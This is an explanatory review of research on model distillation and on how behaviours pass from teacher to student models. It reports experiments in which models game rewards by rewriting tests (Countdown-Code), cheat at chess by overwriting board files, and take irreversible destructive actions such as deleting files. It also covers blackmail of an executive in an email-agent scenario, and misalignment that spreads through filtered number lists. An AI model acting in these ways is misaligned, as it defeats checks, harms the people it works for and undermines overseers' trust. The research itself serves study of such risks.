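A language model is also a policy, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. After a model has learned to predict ordinary text, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then often reward it for answers that pass a check, such as code that passes its tests. By 2026, several developers had added a stage in which a model learns from other models that have already been through this training.

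The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on transcripts of the teacher's answers, often with its reasoning. This is ordinary behavior cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer and the teacher scores each token, usually with the reverse KL divergence that Czarnecki and colleagues studied.

### How laboratories merge their specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has entirely replaced its stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation. The company first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each on its own rewards, and then uses more than ten teachers to train a single student. The student learns from the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and from the coding specialist on programming tasks. The company says this largely avoids the performance loss that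 often comes from mixing the rewards or merging the specialists' weights.

Some of the specialists differ in how long they reason, because DeepSeek penalized long answers to different degrees. The finished model therefore has three levels of effort, and an instruction at the start of the prompt helps select the highest. Like Gato, the model has no single teacher whose goal it could inherit.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar merger of twelve specialists. The developers decided against fine-tuning the student on the teachers' transcripts because it would get no guidance after its own mistakes. They also left task reward out of this stage. This gave up the chance for the student to surpass its teachers, but the developers only wanted it to match them.

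Other developers combine the methods differently. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training experts in seven areas, including tool use and human preference, then building a generalist through distillation and further reinforcement learning. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes merging several fine-tuned models into one student before the specialists teach it. If a model gets more reward during this process, its goals could have come from that reward, as with a kickstarted agent. Solar Open 2's merger is closer to pure copying.

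Teacher and student often start from the same model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that specialists tend to stay close to the student if they are trained from a shared starting point by reinforcement learning in one field. Specialists that also go through further pretraining and fine-tuning can drift far from the student, and merging them then works less well. One reason the paper gives is that some training questions reduce the distillation loss faster than they improve the student's abilities.

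### Five software specialists become one agent

In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to agents that operate a computer using screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, one each for a code editor, an image editor, a media player, a presentation program and a word processor. They then had the specialists carry out tasks from their own training and fine-tuned a new model on 3,500 successful runs, including the specialists' reasoning. They trained this model further by reinforcement learning in all five programs.

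| Agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3% |
| Five specialists, each in its own program | 32.2% |
| Generalist trained directly on reward | 30.6% |
| Generalist with fine-tuning only | 27.9% |
| Generalist with distillation, then reward | 34.5% |

The final generalist beat the specialist in every program, though only by 0.7 points in the presentation program. The generalist trained only with fine-tuning is apparently the same model before its last training stage. If so, copying transferred about four fifths of the specialists' improvement, and training with reward produced the rest. Schmitt and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepMind Lab.

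Gato's developers filtered episodes by return, whereas Sun and colleagues used a second model to judge whether a run had succeeded. In a test on other agents' runs in professional and office software, only 69.3% of the runs this model classified as successful had succeeded. Such a filter will let through some runs that only look successful.

### A few transcripts that cheat

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such transcripts include cheating. In their task, a model has to combine some numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives two Python files, one with the puzzle and a space for the answer, the other with the test that checks it, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, rewrite the test to accept anything, or change the target to a number it can reach. The training reward depends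 only on whether the test passes. Khalifa and colleagues check the arithmetic separately and count a wrong answer that passes as reward hacking.

The teacher was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which wrote 16,000 transcripts. It sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find a solution, though nobody had asked it to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 transcripts that passed, as a developer with no access to the true answers might. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, contained hacks. After fine-tuning on the retained transcripts, the students trained by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles.

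One student, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, went through three versions of the experiment:

| Fine-tuning before the reward stage | Hacking at the start of the reward stage | Hacking at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported as a learned behavior | Did not learn to hack |
| All transcripts that passed, 1.2% with hacks | Nearly zero | 96.3% |
| The same transcripts without the hacks | Nearly zero | Nearly zero |

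The third row is the important control because it rules out the possibility that fine-tuning on this task makes the student hack regardless of what the transcripts contain. The student in that row also had the highest rate of honest solutions, about 78%.

Results varied among other student models. Of eight models that went straight to the reward stage without training on transcripts, two learned to hack. Of the six that did not, Qwen3-8B hacked in most cases after fine-tuning on the contaminated data, Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B did so in fewer than 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

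Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect of contamination using sets of 2,000 transcripts in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every level, though it took longer to reach that rate at 5%. With 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and its coding version at about 40%. Both reached roughly 45% to 52% with more contamination.

Llama-3.2-3B therefore hacked far more after training on 2,000 transcripts that included 100 hacks than after training on 15,599 that included nearly 190. The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number, at least for small models. But the percentages may not measure the effect of the hacks alone. Qwen2.5-3B was one of the two models that learned to hack without any transcripts, and it then hacked about 60% of the time. Training on mostly honest transcripts may have made it hack less.

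### What the student copied and what reward amplified

Before the reward stage, the students hacked almost as rarely as their teacher. They had picked up the hack by copying, but it became common only after training with reward. In that training, a student attempts each puzzle eight times, and the method strengthens the attempts that score above the average for that puzzle. A successful hack exceeds the average by the most on puzzles where the honest attempts fail, which are also the puzzles where o4-mini tended to cheat.

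Each training step covered 32 puzzles, with 256 attempts in total. A student that hacks 1.2% of the time would produce about three hacks per step. A student that hacks once in 100,000 attempts would produce about one every 390 steps, and the reward stage lasted only about 625 steps. A small difference in what the student copied can therefore determine whether there are any hacks for reward to reinforce.

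The student, Qwen2.5-7B, may also have copied a particular way of hacking. When it hacked, it almost always rewrote the test, as in the transcripts it was trained on. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack from reward alone, always changed the target number instead. The two models also differ in size, which may partly explain why they hacked differently.

These results do not mean that the students inherited a goal of cheating from o4-mini. Their teacher solved nearly all of the puzzles honestly and hacked when it got stuck, so a student that hacks 96% of the time no longer follows its teacher's policy. It was pushed to hack by a reward that Khalifa and colleagues had deliberately left open to abuse.

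Transcripts from language models, unlike recordings of Atari games, often state a purpose. Khalifa and colleagues trained their students on o4-mini's summarized reasoning as well as its answers. In one example, the trained Qwen2.5-7B tries several combinations, fails, and writes, "To guarantee the test passes, we can override the test suite itself." A student can learn such a sentence as just another string of tokens, but it could also learn to use the stated purpose to choose its next step, which would help it predict the rest of the transcript.

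The behavior spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed students some of the tests and hid the others. Among answers that passed the visible tests, the share with hacks rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after both training stages, and from 4% to 41% for the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The increase can be dated to one stage only in Qwen3-8B, where the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after the reward stage, so it came mostly from reward rather than copying. The students typically wrote the expected answers directly into their code, and Khalifa and colleagues conclude that they had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. That may be right, but the automated monitor looked specifically for answers of this kind, so its definition of a hack partly explains the change of technique.

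### A student with its teacher's working habits

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compares how ten coding agents work. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model fine-tuned on transcripts from another, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison covers 284 runs by the teacher and 498 by the student on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Oderinwale sorted the agents' steps into types of action, such as searching, reading a file, editing and running a test.

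The student used every type of action that its teacher used. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the divergence between their action patterns was 0.25, the lowest for any pair of agents. Pairs of models from the same family but different generations averaged 0.518, and the same model in two different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) averaged 0.533. Teacher and student also shared their most distinctive habit, creating a file and then immediately running a test. That sequence made up 2.9% of the teacher's transitions between actions and 2.3% of the student's.

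The student and teacher had less in common at the finer level of tool signatures. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's signatures, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence for this.

It is also unclear how much of the similarity came from distillation. Both agents used the same scaffold, which might lead any model to take similar steps. Several other agents in the study used it too and were less similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scaffold is probably not the whole explanation. Testing the original Qwen model on the same tasks would help show how much training on Claude's transcripts increased the similarity, but the study lacks that comparison.

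Even if distillation explains all of the similarity, a shared procedure is weak evidence of shared goals. Suppose one agent aims to fix a bug and another aims to make the visible tests pass. Both will search the code, edit a file and run a test, and on most bugs they will stop at the same point. They differ when a test is wrong, or when the quickest way to pass it leaves the bug in place. Countdown-Code deliberately creates such cases, but a comparison of action frequencies does not isolate them. Two agents with the same goal can also have different habits, as when one programmer writes tests first and another reads the whole file.

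### Harder problems than the teacher covered

On-policy distillation also covers only the problems that developers supply. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested how much of a teacher's ability carries over to problems harder than those used for distillation. They first trained a small model on arithmetic problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They then made one copy the teacher by training it with reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, and trained a second copy to learn from the teacher on the same problems.

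On familiar problems, the student gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement over their common starting point. On problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither had practiced, it gained 76% to 86%. So the student acquired most of the teacher's ability to go beyond its training, but a smaller share than it gained on familiar problems.

Experiments with the larger model Qwen3-8B were less encouraging:

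| Teacher | Student's score on familiar benchmarks, relative to the teacher | Student's change from its starting point on harder benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists trained on reward from the same model | 97.1% | −8.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B, a larger general model | 99.3% | −3.0 points |

The specialists had lost 11.4 points on the harder benchmarks, so the first group of students inherited a milder form of their weakness. The specialists' loss partly follows from the definition, because Wang and colleagues classed a benchmark as unfamiliar if any specialist fell to 97% of the starting model's score or below. The second row is better evidence, because Qwen3-32B was generally stronger than the student on these benchmarks and the student still got worse. Combining a more capable teacher with broader data removed the loss.

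Students also had difficulty combining skills. Those that learned coding from one teacher and the handling of long documents from another improved at both, but not at coding tasks with long documents. All of these results concern competence rather than goals, since the aim in a harder mathematics problem is still to find the correct answer.

### When agreement with the teacher lowers the score

A student can also get worse by accurately copying its teacher's choice of method. Suppose a problem can be solved by an elegant method or a laborious one. The teacher uses the elegant method 90% of the time and nearly always succeeds with it. The student succeeds in 20% of its attempts with the elegant method and 60% with the laborious one. It solves the problem 40% of the time if it chooses evenly between the methods, but only 24% of the time if it copies the teacher's preference.

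Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, prove a general version of this. They consider a student that moves slightly toward its teacher at one step and continues as before. Its expected reward initially changes at the rate

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_S(a)},\; Q(a)\right)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the student's own chance of success after taking it. In the example, the covariance is about −0.22, so the student agrees more with the teacher and solves fewer problems.

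A stronger model may be a worse teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher's usefulness depends on whether its token probabilities distinguish the student's correct answers from its wrong ones. In some pairs of models, those probabilities favor plainly bad answers.

### Repetition that the teacher scores highly

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, describe the teacher as an implicit reward model, because training reinforces tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student did. They used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model with no fine-tuning, and tested both on competition mathematics.

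| Model | Correct answers | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The problem could be seen in the teacher's scores before training began, but not in the training curves, where the loss fell as smoothly as in a successful run. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's scores. The top tenth were especially long and repetitive, and almost none were correct, yet distillation then made such answers common.

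The teacher favored text that it would hardly ever write itself because it scored each token given what the student had already written. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with Qwen3-8B as the teacher of the same small model. In one answer, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Once a phrase has appeared many times, any language model will predict it again. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When Yu and colleagues gave the teacher a looping answer to continue, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

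Suppose that, partway through a loop, the student repeats the phrase with probability 0.90 and the teacher would repeat it with probability 0.999. The score for repeating is ln(0.999/0.90), or about +0.1, so training makes repetition slightly more likely. The score for breaking out is ln(0.001/0.10), or about −4.6, so training strongly discourages it. A student that fully adopts the teacher's probabilities will repeat the phrase about 1,000 times on average before stopping, up from about ten.

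During training, the share of repetitive answers on a fixed set of problems rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. Across nine mathematics benchmarks, the average answer grew from 13,465 to 22,395 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 6.9%. The same student reached 16.3% accuracy when it trained without a teacher, on reward for correct answers.

Yu and colleagues call this "student-induced teacher hacking". In both studies, the update for each token depends on that token's own score, not on its effect on later tokens. The student falls into a loop by chance, and training then makes the loop harder to leave, so "hacking" here doesn't require the student to seek out loops because they make agreement easy.

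Either way, the student is optimizing its token-by-token agreement with the teacher. This objective comes from the distillation loss, and optimizing it reproduces neither the teacher's goal nor its normal behavior, since the student's answers repeat endlessly and don't solve the problems. As with the CoinRun agents, the measured outcome differs from the intended one, but here the flawed measure is part of the copying process.

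The remedies support this explanation. Cui and colleagues kept the same teacher but left out of the loss any answers that hit the length limit, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Fine-tuning the student on good examples beforehand prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to 16.4%, though that student also started out stronger. Yu and colleagues limited the most extreme corrections and trained directly on likely continuations that the student had missed. Accuracy reached 20.3%, and answers shrank to 7,294 tokens.

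### Why distillation sometimes works, and what it can add

Both groups also studied a pair of models that did not collapse. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was made by training the student's starting model with reinforcement learning. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%, without severe repetition. In the pairs that collapsed, the teachers were larger general models and the student had no fine-tuning, so they resemble the laboratories' mergers less than this pair does. Collapse is therefore less likely to be a problem for specialists that stay close to their student.

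Even the successful student mostly became more reliable at what it could already do. Cui and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers to each problem and checked the doubtful ones by hand. The student solved 73 problems at least once before distillation and 65 afterward, all of them among the original 73. More samples might change the count, and the experiments covered only small models and mathematics.

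This may happen because a student cannot be scored on tokens it never writes. Yu and colleagues looked at positions in the collapsed pair where the teacher's most probable token was not among the student's top sixteen. The student gave that token a median probability of about 0.0002, so on average it would write the token once in nearly 5,000 attempts from the same position. Comparing the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, as DeepSeek does, reduces noise in the training signal but doesn't change its average.

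Fine-tuning on transcripts can teach a student behavior it would rarely produce itself, because every token the teacher wrote becomes a target. In Countdown-Code, a few transcripts taught students a trick that they had not found through reward alone. So if a teacher pursues a goal in ways its student never tries, the student is more likely to learn them from transcripts than from its own attempts.

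## Dispositions that pass through filtered data

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from their transcripts, the student no longer learned to hack. But students can also pick up a tendency from data that contain no visible example of it, so reading the training data and deleting anything objectionable is not always enough.

The corridor example left open whether slight differences between two teachers' actions are enough to pass on a goal. A filter that screens out bad actions leaves such differences in place, so experiments with filtered data are a good way to find out how much they can pass on.

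### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) named the effect subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt (instructions given before the user's request) to tell a language model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, this student named owls more often than it had before training. Computer code and written-out reasoning also transmitted traits, and students of misaligned teachers became misaligned.

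The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers with a malicious system prompt, and 29.55% of the students' valid answers were misaligned. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened teachers' resistance to harmful requests by different amounts and measured the students' shift as a fraction of their teachers'. This fraction reached 0.61 for a Qwen2.5 model. For Llama-2 it was 0.25 to 0.32, but only when the teacher's shift exceeded a threshold.

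Lists of numbers can contain evidence that the teacher who wrote them was prompted to love owls. Suppose the system prompt raises the probability that the teacher picks an even number from 50% to 51%. Each pick then carries an average of 0.0002 nats of evidence about the prompt, too little for anyone reading the lists to notice. But 10,000 lists of ten numbers carry 20 nats, enough to favor the prompted teacher over the unprompted one as their source by nearly 500 million to one. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that what a prompted teacher writes is, on average, more probable under its own prompt than under a neutral one. The average difference in log-probability is the KL divergence between the two output distributions.

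They also measured how the signal builds up. The strength of the bias in a single list barely predicted how one training step on it would move the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they grouped the lists by strength and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85.

### Why the starting weights matter

A student can learn the preference for owls from this evidence only if it connects even numbers with owls, and there is no reason to expect a different model to do so. The preference did not transfer when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

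Cloud and colleagues explain this with an argument about a single training step, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate in a convenient form. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that made the teacher what it is. Let $J$ describe how the outputs that the student copies respond to small changes in the weights. The student's first step $\delta$ toward the teacher's outputs then satisfies

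$$\delta \propto J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta \propto \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. It leads partly toward the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the copied outputs at all. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one small step that lowered some other loss, such as a loss for failing to name owls. To a first approximation, the student's step lowers that loss too, even though its training data contains no questions about animals.

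The argument fails if the student and teacher have different starting points. Most of the difference between their outputs then comes from those starting points, and reducing it need not move the student in the direction of $\Delta$. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles traits into numbers, so that only a student with the same random wiring can recover the traits. The comparison would also explain why shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the signal.

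Even when the teacher and student share a starting point, the argument covers only a small first step, and only changes that show in the outputs. Zhang and Chen tested both limits in small image classifiers. In one experiment, the teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights, saw only images of noise, and was trained to match six extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. It learned to recognize digits nearly as well as the teacher. The transfer got worse when the teacher had moved very far from its starting point.

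In the other experiment, Zhang and Chen started with a network that could classify both digits and clothing. They trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a copy of the original network to match the teacher's answers on digits alone. A very narrow network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, wider ones picked up less, and two convolutional networks (the usual design for images) picked up almost none, while the paper's quantum networks picked up 95%. So starting from the same network is not enough to pass on the confusion if the teacher's answers on the copied task reflect little of what changed in the teacher.

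### A direction in the activations

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior in a particular way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a system prompt like "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that training a student on number sequences the teacher generates installs a similar vector in the student.

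They tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, but kept the prompt, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they reset the student's activations along its learned direction to their original values, more than half of its preference for the animal disappeared. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model also produced the preference. The account also helps predict when transfer will fail. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the untrained model's stated preferences, and students didn't acquire a preference for those animals either.

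Blank and colleagues got the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they updated all the weights in three models, the preference did not rise above its original level. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) adds that the effect in Qwen weakens or vanishes if the system prompt at test time differs from the one used in training, even though the default prompt only introduces the model as a helpful assistant from Alibaba. A goal should survive much larger changes in circumstances, so a preference that depends on such a prompt is a poor model of one.

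A fondness for cats is a very simple trait, and researchers have since tried to pass on tendencies that affect how an agent acts.

### Agents that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on 150 tasks that required an irreversible action, such as deleting a file or closing an account. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as recording the results of a test. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean". The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original Llama on the remaining plans.

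The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the agent could delete something or choose a milder action like archiving it. Dang and colleagues also trained two kinds of control student. One kind learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

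In the first version of the test, the agent only had to state its plan. In the second, it could look things up, its actions took effect, and it had up to eight turns. The table shows how often its first real action was destructive and how often a multi-turn run ended with something irreversibly destroyed.

| Model | Destructive first, plan only | Destructive first, multi-turn | Something destroyed, multi-turn |
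|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Even the random-task teacher's student, a control, became much more destructive in the first test, apparently because training on terse plans taught it to commit to an action immediately. This effect nearly disappeared once looking things up was free. The deleting teacher's student still chose a destructive first action 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action student, and that difference is the better measure of what it inherited from its teacher.

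The figure of 35.5% is the average of three training runs, which gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A language model that checked the 1,200 filtered plans found one destructive plan. Removing it raised the 8.8% result to 27.8%, whereas the result would be expected to fall if that plan explained the effect. The results vary so much that the size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with shell commands. The teacher learned to choose chmod, a command that changes file permissions, before considering alternatives. It wrote plans for monitoring a computer, and the filter removed any mention of chmod. The student's rate of choosing chmod first in permission tasks rose from 5% to 30%, while the control student's stayed at 5%. The test had only 20 tasks, and one of the five teacher-student pairings showed no change.

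It is unclear what carried the tendency. The visible choice of actions doesn't seem to explain it, because the surviving plans used milder tools than the reversible-action teacher's plans did, and a student that copied those choices would have become more cautious. The filter may itself have conveyed information about the teacher. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and hardly any of the controls', so the selection of surviving prompts held information about the teacher that no single plan did. But in larger models the filter removed much less and the tendency still passed, so heavy filtering can't be necessary.

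The students had acquired a default for unclear situations, which an explicit instruction usually overrode. When the instructions forbade destruction, the students took destructive actions in 0% to 3% of trials in almost every condition, so they had not become reckless in general.

### Correct answers from teachers with different priorities

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) came close to comparing identical students trained by teachers with different goals. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios that end in a decision, training one copy to accept harm to people and the other to avoid it. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained students on the correct answers.

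They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option in 56.3% of cases and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. Their students differed in the same direction, although they started from different base models and their training data had nothing to do with safety. The figures were 58.7% and 31.0% for students based on Qwen2.5-7B, and 51.5% and 28.1% for those based on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Students based on a Mistral model showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

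Tang and Yen then looked for the signal in the answers. At each position, they compared the token each teacher was most likely to write next. The two teachers differed at only about 2% of positions, often over ordinary words such as "how", "rather" or "outcome". Tang and Yen trained new students on the same answers with those positions left out of the loss and, for comparison, trained others with an equal number of random positions left out.

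| Student | Left out of the loss | Harm avoidance, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nothing | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random positions | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Positions where the teachers disagree | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Nothing | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |
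| Granite-4.1-8B | Random positions | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Positions where the teachers disagree | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 points |

Dropping the disagreements, a small part of the text, removed 64% of the gap for Granite and 28% for Qwen compared with dropping random positions, without significantly affecting accuracy. The difference also remained after a third model paraphrased the answers. Later training on human safety preferences made the students more careful, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified Qwen3-32B.

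These results don't show that the students inherited a concern for human welfare, or a lack of it. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more reluctant to act in ManagerBench's control cases, where only property is at risk, so part of what they learned may have been plain caution. On two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the students showed no consistent order. When Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher, the split was weaker, and it was nearly absent with Granite as the student.

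In on-policy distillation, the student writes the transcripts, so screening them can't help keep out the teacher's dispositions. Tang and Yen still found a gap with this method, though a smaller one, of 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used teachers that had learned to give harmful advice and students that started from the same model, and found stronger transfer with on-policy distillation than with fine-tuning on transcripts. The training prompts controlled how much misalignment passed to the student, while the teacher largely determined the kinds of tasks in which it appeared.

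### Blackmail in one student and not in another

Experimenters gave all of these teachers their traits on purpose, but Google's Gemma 4 31B already had a tendency to blackmail in a test scenario from Anthropic. In that scenario, an AI agent that handles a company's email discovers an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. In the version where the agent's assigned goal conflicts with the company's plans, Gemma uses blackmail nearly every time.

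Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model from a different family, did so in 4.7% of runs. After fine-tuning on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts, it did so in 26% (21% to 31% across three training runs). The same kind of fine-tuning left Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which has had no chat training, at 0% to 1%. Both students engaged with the scenario and both were clumsy with the email tool, so an inability of the smaller model to handle the scenario doesn't explain the gap very convincingly.

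About 4% of the prompts involved role-play. Deleting them had no effect on Nemotron, which still blackmailed in 26% of runs. Keeping them but replacing Gemma's answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered the rate to 8.7%. Apparently Nemotron could learn the tendency from the rest of Gemma's answers, and a few hundred counterexamples did more than deletion to suppress it. Gemma acquired the tendency during ordinary development, but it is unknown whether reinforcement learning or another stage of training produced it.

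### A chess cheat's number lists

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher whose trait did come from reward. The task was to play chess against a program so strong that a language model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. The researchers searched for a steering vector that would make Qwen3.6-27B cheat. At each of eleven steps, they had the model play with 16 variations of the vector, then moved the vector toward those that earned higher reward. The reward counted both wins and how far the model had gone in its attempts to cheat. With the final vector, the model won 90.6% of its games.

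This teacher then wrote number lists, and three copies of the original model, the students, trained on 100,000 of them. This training included no chess games or cheating, but the students tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of their games, and won 43.2% overall. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Students of an unmodified teacher, and of teachers steered in random directions, tried in at most 7.3%.

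It is unclear whether the students learned a desire to win or just a readiness to tamper with files. The reward reinforced both, and in this game tampering helps a player win. A test in which tampering forfeits the game could separate the two. Testing the students on tasks unrelated to chess would also help. Nobody has reported either test for these students.

More complicated behaviors also passed, though less completely. After training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, students counted letters correctly in 59.8% of cases, up from 27.3%. The best steering vector Dubiński and colleagues found reached 48.8% and, unlike the students, failed completely on counts larger than those it had been fitted to. So steering vectors probably don't explain everything that students can learn this way.

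The chess students had an advantage because they learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of just the numbers it wrote. The probabilities give a student far more information per list. In another experiment, a student trained only on the written numbers needed 4.5 million lists to pick up a trait that students trained on the probabilities had learned from 90,000.

### Transfers that failed

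Transfer between model families often fails. Dubiński and colleagues trained an Nvidia Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and its accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. The model could learn to count when trained on the task directly, so it didn't lack the ability. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between different models. Blank and colleagues offer the explanation that the direction that represents a trait in Qwen makes Qwen's number lists easier to predict, but the corresponding direction in the open model OLMo doesn't help OLMo predict them.

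Yet Tang and Yen's Granite and Mistral students learned from Qwen teachers, and Nemotron learned to blackmail from Gemma. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the share of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5% across three runs in a Qwen student of the deleting Llama, although one run ended at 3.6%. Number lists probably pass on a trait only through quirks that a near-copy of the teacher shares. Ordinary prose also carries word choices and habits of reasoning that affect any language model in much the same way, even if no human reader would connect them with the trait. Imprinting survives paraphrasing, whereas shuffling numbers removes their signal, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a shared starting point accounts for only some of these results.

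Attempts to pass on conditional behavior have had mixed results. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to destroy things only when a certain phrase was present. The teacher's first action was destructive in 18% to 64% of trials with the phrase and 6% to 12% without it, but its three students' rates changed by one percentage point or less. The teacher had been destructive in only half of its training examples, so its habit may have been too weak to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues had more success with a teacher that answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for the others. But when the researchers trained adapters of the same rank on all the layers instead of only the attention layers, the rate never exceeded 1%. These results suggest that a goal an agent pursues only in certain circumstances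 would be harder to pass on than a general inclination.

### What a fresh student leaves behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied abilities that a teacher still has but no longer shows. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. Such suppression is shallow, and a little fine-tuning on Korean text restores the ability. They then distilled the suppressed model into a new network with random weights and tried to restore the student's Korean in the same way. The student relearned it much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. The results were similar when they suppressed a model's multiplication and division but kept its addition and subtraction.

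A companion experiment shows that the starting weights made the difference. Lee and colleagues trained two students to imitate a model that had never learned Korean. One started from random weights and the other from the bilingual model. Both came to match their teacher's outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, and the other did not. Two networks with nearly the same behavior can therefore have very different latent capabilities, which the distillation loss does not measure.

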